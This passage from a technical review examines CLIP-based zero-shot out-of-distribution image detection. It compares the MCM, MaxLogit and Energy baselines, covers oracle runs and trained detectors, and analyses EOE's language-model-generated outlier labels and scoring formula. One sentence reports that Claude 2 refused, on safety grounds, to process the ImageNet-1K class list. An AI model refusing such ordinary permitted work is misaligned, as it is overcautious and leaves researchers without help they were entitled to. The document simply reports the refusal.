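| Near | ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | 88.71% | 88.25% | 90.51% |
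| Fine-grained | 100 birds | 100 other birds | 83.58% | 76.89% | 76.13% |
| Fine-grained | 98 cars | 98 other cars | 83.99% | 72.18% | 73.78% |
| Fine-grained | 50 dishes | 51 other dishes | 43.38% | 41.73% | 44.95% |
| Fine-grained | 18 pet breeds | 19 other breeds | 63.92% | 65.66% | 68.51% |

The regimes overlap a great deal. MCM does better on unlisted dishes, which are fine-grained outliers, than on the near outliers in NINCO.

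### Long and varied lists

The same texture photographs can be easy or hard to reject, depending on the ID classes. MCM accepted 0.02% of the photographs when the ID classes were car models, 0.80% with pet breeds, 4.04% with dishes, 6.99% with birds and 57.85% with ImageNet-1K.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 offer a closer comparison, since both consist of small photographs of everyday things. Cao and colleagues tested both, using house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes as OOD data. MCM's average FPR95 was 15.50% with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 75.11% with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, it reached 98.42% on Places, one of the scene sets, which is worse than random scoring. Some of those scenes may show ID classes, since CIFAR-100 includes forest, mountain and sea.

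A simple calculation shows why a long list causes trouble. Suppose an outlier has a probability q of matching any one ID name well enough to pass, independently of the other names. With K names, its chance of passing is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

If q is 0.1%, the chance is 1% with 10 names, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. An ID image gains much less from a longer list, because its own name is already on it.

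The class names on a real list are not independent, so their variety matters as well as their number. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, but a photograph of a forest fits all of them about equally badly, so it is hardly more likely to match one of the 196 car models than to match a single one. MCM's FPR95 on far outliers was 0.08% with those 196 classes, far below its result with the ten mixed classes of CIFAR-10.

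ImageNet-1K has many varied classes, including honeycombs, spider webs and zebras, and the texture dataset includes honeycombed, cobwebbed and striped surfaces. Cao and colleagues used every texture category, so some of their "far" outliers closely resemble an ID class or even show one.

NINCO and SSB-hard combine this long list of ID classes with outliers close in meaning to them. MCM's AUROC was 74.27% on NINCO and 64.69% on SSB-hard, compared with 98.71% on another near-OOD test, which used ImageNet-10 for the ID classes and ImageNet-20 for the outliers.

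The number of outlier classes seems to matter much less than how close they are to the training classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K against 1,000 and then 10,000 randomly chosen outlier classes. The larger set lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points. Replacing 1,000 distant classes with 1,000 close ones lowered it by five to six points.

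### No baseline wins everywhere

MaxLogit has the lowest FPR95 in six rows of the table, MCM in five and Energy in one. The order can change when the same two datasets swap roles. MCM is clearly the best of the three with ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as the outliers, but it is the worst with the roles reversed.

This is partly because the scores treat the average similarity to the list differently. With birds as the ID classes, MaxLogit, which keeps the average, had a far FPR95 of 0.19%, while MCM, which discards it, had 7.10%. On the mixed list of ImageNet-1K, where the average is less informative, Energy accepted 93.65% of the textures, barely better than random scoring.

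The fine-grained results are harder to explain this way. MaxLogit beat MCM by almost 12 points on cars, but if ID images and outliers all show cars, their average similarity to a list of car names should be about the same, and keeping the average should not help. Perhaps unlisted car models fit the whole list slightly less well than listed ones, but the published averages are not enough to confirm that.

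FPR95 and AUROC can also rank methods differently. On SSB-hard, MaxLogit's FPR95 is half a point better than MCM's, but its AUROC is two points worse.

These reversals affect how large an improvement looks. Switching from MCM to MaxLogit, which uses no new information, lowers the average FPR95 by 4.6 points on the fine-grained tests but raises it by 26 points on far outliers for ImageNet-1K.

### Missing names or missing knowledge

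An image detector based on CLIP can fail for two quite different reasons. The list may lack a name that fits the outlier, or CLIP may be unable to tell the outlier from an ID class even with the right name available. Oracle runs help to separate these causes. Cao and colleagues added the true OOD class names to the list and measured FPR95 again:

| ID classes and outliers | MCM, ID names only | With the true OOD names | Share of errors removed |
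|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10, against ImageNet-20 | 5.00% | 0.20% | 96% |
| ImageNet-20, against ImageNet-10 | 17.40% | 0.20% | 99% |
| ImageNet-1K, against Places | 44.71% | 13.24% | 70% |
| ImageNet-1K, against Textures | 57.85% | 24.29% | 58% |
| Dishes, against other dishes | 43.38% | 11.34% | 74% |
| Pet breeds, against other breeds | 63.92% | 29.17% | 54% |
| Cars, against other cars | 83.99% | 58.31% | 31% |
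| Birds, against other birds | 83.58% | 61.23% | 27% |

In the small near test, nearly all the difficulty came from the missing names. CLIP can distinguish a steam locomotive from a truck if both names are on the list. If "steam locomotive" is missing, a photograph of a steam locomotive may match another vehicle's name closely enough to be accepted as in-distribution.

On fine-grained outliers, the average FPR95 fell from 68.72% to 40.01%, which still leaves many errors. The bird dataset contains 21 kinds of sparrow, and a random split of the species puts some among the listed classes and some among the outliers. Telling the two groups apart requires knowledge of small differences in plumage. CLIP seems to lack much of that knowledge, so the problem would remain even if a language model guessed every missing species correctly.

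Among the fine-grained datasets, the true names removed about three-quarters of the errors on dishes but only about a quarter on birds. A likely reason is that CLIP learned from captions. People who post a photograph of a meal often name the dish, but many who post a photograph of a sparrow probably just call it a bird.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) had already reported a similar test with another CLIP model. Given only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.49%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised this to 94.68%. With CIFAR-10 as ID instead, adding the CIFAR-100 names raised AUROC from 89.17% to 94.68%.

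The two final figures are equal because the score is the total probability that CLIP assigns to the ID names, and the ID and OOD probabilities add up to one. Swapping which list is ID and which is OOD changes each score from p to 1 − p and also swaps the labels, so the AUROC stays the same. The shorter list did better at the start, before both sets of names were used.

An outlier label can also be quite general. To detect house numbers as outliers, Fort and colleagues added the single word "number" to the CIFAR-100 class names, and AUROC rose from 93.05% to 99.67%.

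An oracle run, which uses the outliers' true names, does not guarantee the best possible result. With car models as ID and Places as the outliers, EOE's invented names gave an FPR95 of 0.06%, and the true names gave 0.07%. The Places set has 10,000 images, so the gap is about one image and could easily be chance. Still, another name could fit a scene better than its official label does, especially when the label is vague.

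The result also depends on the formula that combines the cosines. Cao and colleagues reduced EOE's average fine-grained FPR95 from 60.52% to 54.52% by raising one weight in its scoring formula, without changing the outlier labels. A better formula might also lower the oracle's 40.01% using the same names, so that figure may overstate CLIP's limitations.

The text given to CLIP matters too. Lu and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences around the class names with learned ones, using 16 images per class, and added learned prompts for outliers. They report beating earlier methods by 15.26% and 18.88% on the near outliers of two full-spectrum benchmarks. This suggests that CLIP's image vectors contain distinctions that are missed when the text is a plain class name, though the method also learned from labelled ID images.

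On ImageNet-1K, some of the errors that remain with the true names may also come from Places scenes that contain ID objects.

Cao and colleagues report no oracle run on NINCO or SSB-hard, the near sets on which MCM does worst. Their result on the small near test cannot be assumed to hold for these sets, because ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 have 30 classes between them and most are easy to tell apart. It is therefore unknown how much of the failure on SSB-hard comes from missing names.

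### What better image features can do

Researchers also study the near regime with detectors that learn from labelled ID images. In 2021, a common test used CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and the best published AUROC was about 85%. Fort and colleagues raised it to 96%.

They started with a Vision Transformer (ViT), an image network that had already learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. They trained it further on CIFAR-100 and then scored each test image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

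$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here f(x) is the network's feature vector for the image, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how features vary within classes. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for more in directions where ID images hardly vary. The top softmax probability of the same network reached 92%, so most of the gain over the previous best came from the network rather than the new score.

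The researchers also took the test themselves, picking out images of CIFAR-10 classes from a mixture of the two datasets. They reached an AUROC of 96% as well, but do not claim this is the best a person can do. The images are tiny, and the two datasets contain similar categories, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks in CIFAR-10.

The obvious objection is that the network had probably already learned to recognise most of the CIFAR-10 classes used as outliers, because ImageNet-21k contains many animals and vehicles. Fort and colleagues tested part of this objection with a ViT trained on the ImageNet images without labels. Its AUROC was 88.78%, compared with 93.05% for a network trained with labels that reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-100. Labels therefore helped, but training without them still beat the previous best. This does not remove the objection entirely, because the network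 trained without labels had also processed photographs of animals and vehicles.

Earlier exposure cannot be the whole explanation either, because the architecture or training method also made a difference. A large convolutional network also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k reached an AUROC of 90.10%, while a ViT with slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 95.53%.

With a few real outliers, detection was almost perfect. AUROC rose to 98.70% with one labelled image from each of the ten outlier classes, and to 99.46% with ten from each. The features already separated the classes well, so a simple classifier needed very few examples to find the boundary.

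Fort and colleagues ran another near-OOD test on bacterial DNA. The ID data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. With an older network, AUROC was almost unrelated to the outliers' genetic distance from the known bacteria. A transformer first trained to fill in hidden letters of DNA raised the overall AUROC from 64.75% to 77.49% with the Mahalanobis score and made the relation with distance clearer. So more distant outliers are easier to detect only if the network's features reflect that distance.

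### Does accuracy on known classes predict detection?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are better at their ordinary task also tend to be better at rejecting unknown classes. They trained three methods on the standard open-set tests, and the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones was 0.95.

One suggested explanation is based on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its top probability is 70%. More accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of an outlier. However, calibration concerns only images from the known classes. This explanation is an intuition rather than a proof, because a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be confident about an outlier.

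Vaze and colleagues trained the standard baseline for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images and slightly softened labels, and scored images by the top logit instead of the top softmax probability. On a test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose from 57.7% to 83.0%. The average gain over six benchmarks was 15.6 points. The same training also improved a leading specialised method, but its average then differed from the baseline's by only 0.03 points. Much of the apparent progress in rejecting unknown classes had come from better classifiers.

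On ImageNet, the correlation across different kinds of network was weaker, at 0.88 for close outliers and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 or higher for both. Accuracy is therefore a better guide when comparing similar networks than when comparing different designs.

The ViT was an exception, with a better detection score than its accuracy would predict. Vaze and colleagues point out that it had learned some of the "unknown" classes in earlier training. Fort and colleagues' convolutional network had the same advantage and still did worse than a ViT, which suggests that earlier training is not the only reason.

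The correlation fits the oracle results for CLIP. Once CLIP has the outliers' true names, detecting an outlier bird comes close to ordinary classification among 200 species. If CLIP often confuses one sparrow with another, it will also often confuse an in-distribution sparrow with an outlier sparrow.

### Training on species, cars and aircraft

Training on labelled birds can supply some of the knowledge that CLIP lacks. Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 species from the bird dataset that Cao and colleagues used. They started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places, rather than one trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet contains some of the same birds. They sorted the unlisted species by how many visible traits, such as bill shape or breast colour, they shared with listed ones.

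| ID classes | AUROC, less similar outliers | AUROC, more similar outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| 50 aircraft models | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.7% | 72.8% |

All three rows use the top logit as the score. Weighting the two bird results by their numbers of images gives about 82% overall, close to the 81.42% CLIP reached on birds in the oracle run. A classifier trained on the listed species, with no information about the others, did about as well as CLIP did when given every species name. The two studies divided the species differently, so this comparison is only approximate.

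Real outlier images helped surprisingly little in another fine-grained study, *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021). The researchers built tests from four datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds (NABirds), with three random splits per dataset. Each test had 90 to 200 ID classes and 12 to 55 unlisted ones. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse outliers. With birds as ID, for instance, an unlisted bird species was a fine-grained outlier and a butterfly was a coarse one.

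They tested seven detectors, including three that used outlier images in training. When the results are converted to FPR95, most detectors accepted no more than about 20% of coarse outliers. On three of the four datasets, every detector accepted more than 70% of fine-grained outliers. Training on outliers improved the coarse results, but on fine-grained outliers it did not reliably beat using the top softmax probability as the score.

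Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in a two-dimensional picture of the network's feature space. The training outliers surrounded the region where the coarse outliers lay. The fine-grained outliers covered a much wider area, often close to the ID classes or among them. Few training outliers lay there, so outlier exposure gives the network little guidance about images that look almost like ID images. A two-dimensional picture can distort distances between high-dimensional features, but this one agrees with the detection results.

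Their remedy, mixture outlier exposure (MixOE), creates training images between the ID data and the outliers. One version blends the pixels of an ID image and an outlier, and the other pastes a piece of one into the other. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the training target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\, U$$

where $y_{\text{in}}$ is the label of the ID image and U gives equal probability to all K classes. The target probability for the labelled class is λ + (1 − λ)/K. With 200 classes and λ = 0.7, the network should give the correct bird a probability of about 70%. With λ = 0, it should give every bird 0.5%. Confidence is meant to fall gradually as an image moves away from the ID classes, not only once it is far outside them.

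Zhang and colleagues report detection rates higher than or competitive with those of earlier methods on all four datasets, particularly for fine-grained outliers. However, blending a warbler with a chair does not produce another species of warbler. Mixed images can teach a network to be less certain near the ID classes, but they cannot teach it which markings distinguish a bird species outside those classes.

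### Later results

Later work has improved the trained detectors, but these tests are still hard. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) used distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. This raised AUROC by one to two points over Vaze and colleagues' method on birds, cars and aircraft, for both similar and less similar outliers.

Progress on SSB-hard has also been slow. In Vaze and colleagues' 2021 tests, the top logit reached an AUROC of 72.8% and a specialised method reached 74.0%. The best detector in Long and colleagues' 2024 study reached 77.2%. MCM scored lower, at 64.69%, but it is not trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

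*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2024) addresses detectors' frequent reliance on the background or general body shape, which is a weakness in the near regime. A classifier trained to recognize gazelles can easily reject a bird, but a leopard on the same grassland is harder to reject, and a deer is harder still because its body is similar to a gazelle's.

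Yoon and colleagues edited ID photographs with a diffusion model to make a detector rely less on the background. They added noise to a photograph, then used the model to remove it step by step while steering the main object towards another class and keeping the surroundings similar. In one example, a barn became an airliner. Training on such pairs encourages the network to respond to the object, because the backgrounds are too similar to tell the two images apart.

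Their detector reached a near-OOD AUROC of about 88%, roughly six points above earlier methods that also generated outliers. The ID dataset was ImageNet-200, which has a fifth as many classes as ImageNet-1K, so this figure can't be compared with the 77.2% on SSB-hard to measure progress.

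## How does EOE turn a list of class names into a detector?

EOE starts from the ID class names and two ready-made models, a language model and CLIP. The language model takes the K ID names and generates L outlier labels. CLIP's text encoder then converts all K + L names into vectors once, and the detector stores these vectors.

For each test image, CLIP's image encoder produces one vector. The detector computes that vector's cosine similarity to every stored name, then combines the K + L cosines into a single score, which it compares with the threshold.

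Despite its name, EOE trains no network on outliers, unlike the outlier exposure of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich.

EOE's language model generates the outlier labels before testing and never receives the test images, so the labels have to work for outliers that nobody has seen yet. ZOC, a zero-shot method from 2022, instead used a trained image-description model to generate candidate names for every test image. Cao and colleagues consider this approach ill-suited to large datasets. The prompt partly determines how well EOE's labels work.

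### The three prompts

In the slides for their paper, Cao and colleagues explain that MCM already rejects most outliers that look nothing like the ID classes, and that the outliers it mistakes for ID images often resemble those classes, as a wolf resembles a husky. They therefore look for outlier labels that are visually similar to the ID classes. The language model works from text alone, but its training text contains many descriptions of what things look like.

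The wording depends on the regime:

| Regime | Request to the language model | ID classes in the sample | Some of the sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Group the ID classes into broad categories, then list things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them | 101 dishes | Orchid, watermelon, sunflower, neon graffiti |
| Near | List a few things that look like this one class but come from a different domain | Horse | Zebra, giraffe, deer |
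| Fine-grained | List other members of the same category that are missing from the ID list | 50 dishes | Lychee, durian, affogato, pizza |

All three prompts begin with a solved example, then ask the question about the real ID classes, and end with the opening words of an answer followed by a dash. The model continues from the dash, producing a bulleted list that a program can read.

For far OOD detection, EOE groups the classes first, so the number of outlier labels need not grow with the number of ID classes. A thousand ImageNet classes may reduce to a few groups, such as animals, vehicles and household objects, and 500 labels can cover look-alikes for all of them. The full list of class names still has to fit into the prompt.

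The resemblance can be very loose. In the solved example, the ID classes are a husky, a Garfield cat, churches and a truck. The answers are black stone, mountain, ginkgo tree, river and rapeseed, and a river has no obvious resemblance to any of the four ID classes.

Cao and colleagues print 300 of the labels that the model produced for ImageNet-1K. Nearly all describe landscapes, weather, flowers or the night sky, such as "Misty waterfall", "Rolling green hills" and "Milky Way galaxy". The solved example may have encouraged this, since two of its five answers are a mountain and a river. The same run of about fifty labels, from "Lavender field" to "Desert oasis with camels", appears more than once, so far fewer than 300 are distinct.

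For near OOD detection, EOE's prompt covers one ID class at a time, because a broad category is too coarse when the outliers are close to particular ID classes. For example, "horse" suggests "zebra" as an outlier label, which "animal" would not. The number of outlier labels therefore grows with the number of ID classes.

The sample answers for "horse" include zebras, giraffes and deer, which are all hoofed mammals like the horse. They do not quite follow the prompt, which specifies things outside the horse's own group and from a different domain. The worked example, which gives trumpets, helmets and rucksacks for a water jug, fits that wording better. The mismatch probably helps for "horse", though, because zebra is one of the actual outlier classes when ImageNet-10 is the ID dataset.

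The drawback of handling one class at a time is that a suggested label may match or resemble another ID class, because the prompt for "horse" does not include the rest of the ID list. For example, "deer" is similar to "antelope", which is also an ImageNet-10 class.

In **fine-grained** detection, the ID classes and the outliers belong to the same category. If both are birds, the detector needs the names of other birds, since labels from another domain are of little use. The user supplies the category, such as "bird", and the prompt includes the full ID list with an instruction not to repeat anything on it. The prompt does not mention visual similarity, presumably because members of one category tend to look alike.

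This prompt is the most likely to produce a true outlier class, because the possible answers are limited. For the 50 dishes, one sample answer is pizza, which is among the 51 dishes used as outliers. The sample answers also include lychee and durian, which are fruits rather than dishes, so the model does not always stay at the right level of detail.

### Settings and filters

For the main results, Cao and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model that accepts long prompts. They set its temperature to 0, which makes the model favour the most probable continuation at every step. This temperature is separate from τ, the temperature in the MCM formula.

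In the EOE experiments, the language model was asked for 500 outlier labels for each ID dataset in the far and fine-grained tests. In the near tests it was asked for three per class, which gives 30 for ImageNet-10 and 60 for ImageNet-20 before any filtering. The detection results were averaged over three runs of the language model for each ID dataset. A deployed detector would normally use a single list, so its performance could be somewhat better or worse than the average.

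Two filters remove unsuitable labels. In the near test, string matching deletes any label that repeats an ID name. The second filter is the 0.85 limit on cosine similarity described earlier, which Cao and colleagues report using only when ImageNet-20 is the ID dataset.

String matching catches only identical text. ImageNet-20 includes spotted salamanders, common newts and efts (young newts), so a label such as "salamander" would pass the string filter and could make the detector reject real salamanders.

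The same problem can arise on datasets where the similarity filter isn't applied. The outlier labels printed for ImageNet-1K include "Hot air balloon" and "Tropical coral reef", although "balloon" and "coral reef" are ImageNet-1K classes. A good photograph of a balloon therefore closely matches a label on both the class list and the outlier list.

Labels can also be too far from the ID classes. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) describes how outlier labels that are only loosely connected to the ID classes leave a region between the two groups that a detector cannot separate reliably. Its method fills that region with artificial vectors, made by combining the vectors of outlier labels and ID classes. A similarity limit such as 0.85 is therefore a compromise, because a lower limit protects more ID images but also removes the labels most likely to catch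 a close outlier.

### The score

Let $s_{K+1}, \dots, s_{K+L}$ be the cosines between the image and the outlier labels, numbered on from the ID cosines $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The EOE score is

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{1\le i\le K} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j}} \;-\; \beta \max_{K<k\le K+L} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j}}$$

The first part is the largest softmax value among the ID names, as in MCM, except that the denominator sums over both lists. The second part is the largest softmax value among the outlier labels, multiplied by a weight β. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.25 for the main results in all three regimes.

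Because the denominator includes the outlier labels, the ID names receive a smaller share of the total when an image fits those labels well. The subtraction then penalises the image again, based on its best match among the outlier labels. Cao and colleagues added the subtraction because they found that the outlier labels had too little influence through the denominator alone.

An example with invented cosines shows both effects. The ID classes are horse and truck, and the outlier labels are zebra and submarine. One image is a poor photograph of a horse, perhaps blurred or taken from an odd angle, and the other is a clear photograph of a zebra.

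| Photograph | Horse | Truck | Zebra | Submarine | MCM | EOE, β = 0 | EOE, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor horse photo | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.517 | 0.263 | 0.201 |
| Zebra photo | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.525 | 0.260 | 0.192 |

MCM uses only the horse and truck columns. The zebra fits "horse" slightly better than the poor horse photo does, and it fits "truck" worse, so MCM gives the zebra the higher score. Any threshold that accepts the horse also accepts the zebra.

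For the horse photo, the exponentials of the four cosines are 1.297, 1.209, 1.221 and 1.197, which add up to 4.925. The share for "horse" is 1.297/4.925 = 0.263, and the share for "zebra", the higher-scoring of the two outlier labels, is 0.248. The EOE score is therefore 0.263 − 0.25 × 0.248 = 0.201. The same steps give 0.192 for the zebra photo, so the horse photo now correctly ranks higher.

With β = 0, the larger denominator alone puts the scores in the correct order in this small example, at 0.263 to 0.260. The subtraction only widens the gap from about 0.003 to 0.009.

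### Why the subtraction matters more on a long list

Real lists have hundreds of outlier labels, and one good match among them hardly changes the denominator. Suppose the outlier list holds "zebra" and 499 other labels, each with a cosine of 0.18 to both photographs. The cosines for horse, truck and zebra stay the same. The scores, multiplied by 1,000 to make them readable, are:

| Photograph | EOE, β = 0 | EOE, β = 0.25 |
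|---|---|---|
| Poor horse photo | 2.157 | 1.650 |
| Zebra photo | 2.179 | 1.612 |

With β = 0, the zebra again ranks above the horse. Its excellent match with "zebra" is one term among 502, too little to offset its slightly better match with "horse". With β = 0.25, the horse ranks higher again because the subtraction uses the best outlier match directly.

The first-order expansion used earlier for MCM makes this clearer. Write $s_{\text{ID}}$ for the highest cosine among the ID names, $s_{\text{out}}$ for the highest among the outlier labels, and $\bar{s}$ for the average over both lists. When the cosines are close together,

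$$S_{\text{EOE}} \approx \frac{(1-\beta) + s_{\text{ID}} - \beta\, s_{\text{out}} - (1-\beta)\,\bar{s}}{K+L}$$

With β = 0, the score measures how far the best ID name's cosine is above the average cosine of all the names. A single outlier label contributes only 1/(K + L) of its cosine to that average. With β = 0.25, the best outlier label has a weight of a quarter, regardless of the number of names.

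At β = 1 the average disappears, and the score ranks images approximately by the difference between the two highest cosines. Cao and colleagues also tested that difference as a separate score. With 50 dishes as the ID classes, it had an AUROC of 87.89%, close to the 87.92% of EOE with β = 1.

The labels can still help through the average if many of them fit an outlier. A photograph of a mountain lake resembles dozens of the landscape labels for ImageNet-1K, so it raises the average noticeably. If only one label fits, such as a zebra label among unrelated ones, it needs the subtraction to make a difference.

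Lowering the softmax temperature also gives the best match more influence. The EOE formula has no temperature term, which is equivalent to τ = 1. If we divide the cosines in the 500-label example by τ = 0.01, the softmax value for "horse" is 0.854 on the horse photo and 0.018 on the zebra photo, even with β = 0. The denominator is therefore weak because of the temperature as well as the length of the list.

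### Why the best-matching name does not decide

A simpler detector would reject any image whose best match is an outlier label. Cao and colleagues tried a similar score, which gives such an image the lowest possible value, 1/K, and every other image its ordinary MCM score. Its FPR95 was 100% in two of the three tests, the one with NINCO as the outliers for ImageNet-1K and the one on the split of Food-101.

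This is probably because of how FPR95 sets the threshold. If more than 5% of ID images fit an outlier label better than any ID name, they all receive the lowest score, 1/K. The threshold must then drop to 1/K to accept 95% of ID images, which lets in every outlier too. On textures, this score had an FPR95 of 60.58%, so fewer ID images must have fit a far label best there.

EOE avoids the problem by lowering scores gradually, so an ID image can still pass when its best match is an outlier label. An outlier can pass in the same way. With a threshold of 0.19 in the four-name example, the detector accepts the zebra photo even though "zebra" is its closest name. It would then classify the image as a horse, because it can only answer with ID names.

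The penalty also applies to ID images. In that example, it lowers the horse photo's score by 0.062 and the zebra photo's by 0.068, and only the difference of 0.006 helps separate them. A large β can therefore hurt detection when ID images resemble the outlier labels. Cao and colleagues recommend a β between 0.25 and 0.5, based on results with the same outlier datasets they use for evaluation. A user without outliers cannot directly check whether that range suits a new task.

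### What the method costs

Most of the work at set-up is running the language model. In principle, a single request can produce a far or fine-grained list, though a request for 500 labels may need splitting. The near prompt requires one request per ID class, so ImageNet-10 needs ten. At the same three labels per class, ImageNet-1K would need 1,000 requests and yield up to 3,000 labels.

CLIP's text encoder then processes each name once, as a short sentence, so ImageNet-1K with 500 far labels requires 1,500 sentences. The user has to reset the threshold whenever either list changes, because the scores shrink as the lists grow. With 1,500 names and β = 0.25, typical scores are around 0.75/1,500, or 0.0005.

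Some of the set-up may need manual work. Cao and colleagues found that Anthropic's language model Claude 2 declined to process the ImageNet-1K list on safety grounds, and that Meta's LLaMA2-7B gave answers that did not follow the required format. They used other models for those tests.

The language model may also lack the knowledge to suggest useful labels for specialised or very new ID classes. Cao and colleagues propose first asking it whether it understands the classes, and using plain MCM if it answers no. This check can fail because a language model can give a confident answer about an unfamiliar term. Another option is to describe the classes' visual features in the prompt.

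EOE adds very little computation per image. Like MCM, it runs the image encoder once, but it then compares the result with K + L stored vectors instead of K. The CLIP model in the main tests, ViT-B/16, represents each image or name with 512 numbers, so 500 outlier labels add 500 × 512 = 256,000 multiplications, while the image encoder performs billions. The extra vectors take up about one megabyte at 32-bit precision. Cao and colleagues report no timings, but these figures suggest that EOE runs almost as fast as MCM once the outlier labels have been generated and encoded.

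## How much does EOE improve detection in each regime?

On average, EOE beats the best plain baseline in every regime, but the improvement varies widely. The table compares EOE's results in Cao and colleagues' own tests with the best result from MCM, MaxLogit or Energy. The best baseline sometimes differs between the two measures.

| Test | FPR95, best baseline | FPR95, EOE | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, EOE |
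|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, four small ID datasets | 0.69% (MaxLogit) | 0.21% | 99.79% (MaxLogit) | 99.92% |
| Far, CIFAR-10 | 15.50% (MCM) | 7.01% | 96.41% (MaxLogit) | 97.97% |
| Far, CIFAR-100 | 67.48% (MaxLogit) | 62.45% | 84.26% (MaxLogit) | 85.69% |
| Far, ImageNet-1K | 42.77% (MCM) | 30.09% | 90.77% (MCM) | 92.96% |
| Near, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 | 11.20% (MCM) | 9.07% | 98.29% (MCM) | 98.59% |
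| Near, ImageNet-1K against NINCO | 79.40% (MCM) | 73.63% | 74.27% (MCM) | 76.93% |
| Near, ImageNet-1K against SSB-hard | 88.25% (MaxLogit) | 85.99% | 64.69% (MCM) | 66.36% |
| Fine-grained, four datasets | 64.11% (MaxLogit) | 60.52% | 81.77% (MaxLogit) | 81.82% |

EOE's largest gain in points is on far outliers for ImageNet-1K, where it accepts about 30% fewer outliers than MCM. On SSB-hard, it still accepts 86 of every 100 outliers, less than 3% fewer than MaxLogit.

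### Far outliers

EOE has little room to improve detection on the small far sets, because MaxLogit already accepts only 0.69% of outliers on average. EOE accepts 0.21%. About nine-tenths of that difference comes from the tests with dishes as the ID classes, and most of it from textures, of which MaxLogit accepts 8.33% and EOE 2.45%. With birds, cars or pets as the ID classes, MaxLogit's FPR95 is already below 0.2%.

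The size of EOE's improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Cao and colleagues highlight a 6.98-point improvement over MCM, which scored 7.10% with birds as the in-distribution data. MaxLogit, the best baseline on the same test, scored 0.19%, so EOE improved on it by 0.07 points.

On ImageNet-1K, MCM is the best of the three baselines and the improvement is substantial, but it is uneven:

| Outliers | MCM | EOE |
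|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.92% | 12.29% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 20.40% |
| Places | 44.71% | 30.16% |
| Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% |

On textures, EOE barely changes FPR95 and slightly lowers AUROC, from 86.11% to 85.64%. This is probably because its labels for ImageNet-1K are mostly landscapes and flowers, which suit photographs of scenes and wild species but not close-ups of surfaces.

EOE has a similar weakness in the CIFAR tests. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it more than halved MCM's average FPR95 but did worse than MCM on house numbers (5.78% against 3.98%). With CIFAR-100 as ID, it accepted 68.47% of the house numbers, compared with 64.45% for MCM and 59.05% for MaxLogit.

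### Near and fine-grained outliers

The near result for ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 comes from few images. The published percentages are consistent with 50 test images per class, or 500 for ImageNet-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-20. With ImageNet-10 as ID, EOE lowers FPR95 from MCM's 5.00% to 4.20%, a difference of about eight images. With ImageNet-20 as ID, EOE's 13.93% is well below MCM's 17.40% but almost the same as MaxLogit's 14.00%.

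NINCO is a more demanding test. Compared with MCM, EOE lowers FPR95 there by almost six points and raises AUROC by 2.7 points, but it still accepts nearly three-quarters of the outliers, too many for it to be of much practical use.

For fine-grained outliers, Cao and colleagues report that EOE improves average FPR95 by 3.59 points "compared to MCM", but their results table shows an improvement of 8.20 points over MCM, from 68.72% to 60.52%. The 3.59 points are the gain over MaxLogit, which scored 64.11%. The paper's other headline gains, 2.47 points on the small far sets, 2.13 on near outliers and 12.68 on ImageNet-1K, are all measured against MCM. By that standard the paper understates its fine-grained gain, but 3.59 points is the better guide to what the invented names add, because MaxLogit needs no extra names.

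Even this gain depends on the measure. EOE's average AUROC exceeds MaxLogit's by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. The averages also hide large differences between the datasets:

| ID classes | FPR95, best baseline | FPR95, EOE | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.13% (Energy) | 74.74% | 73.00% (MaxLogit) | 73.41% |
| Cars | 72.18% (MaxLogit) | 76.83% | 74.80% (MaxLogit) | 71.60% |
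| Dishes | 41.73% (MaxLogit) | 37.95% | 91.75% (MCM) | 91.96% |
| Pet breeds | 63.92% (MCM) | 52.55% | 88.49% (MaxLogit) | 90.33% |

EOE helps most on pet breeds. On cars it does worse than MaxLogit by more than four points of FPR95 and three of AUROC, so anyone with a list of car models would get better detection without the language model.

### How close EOE comes to the true names

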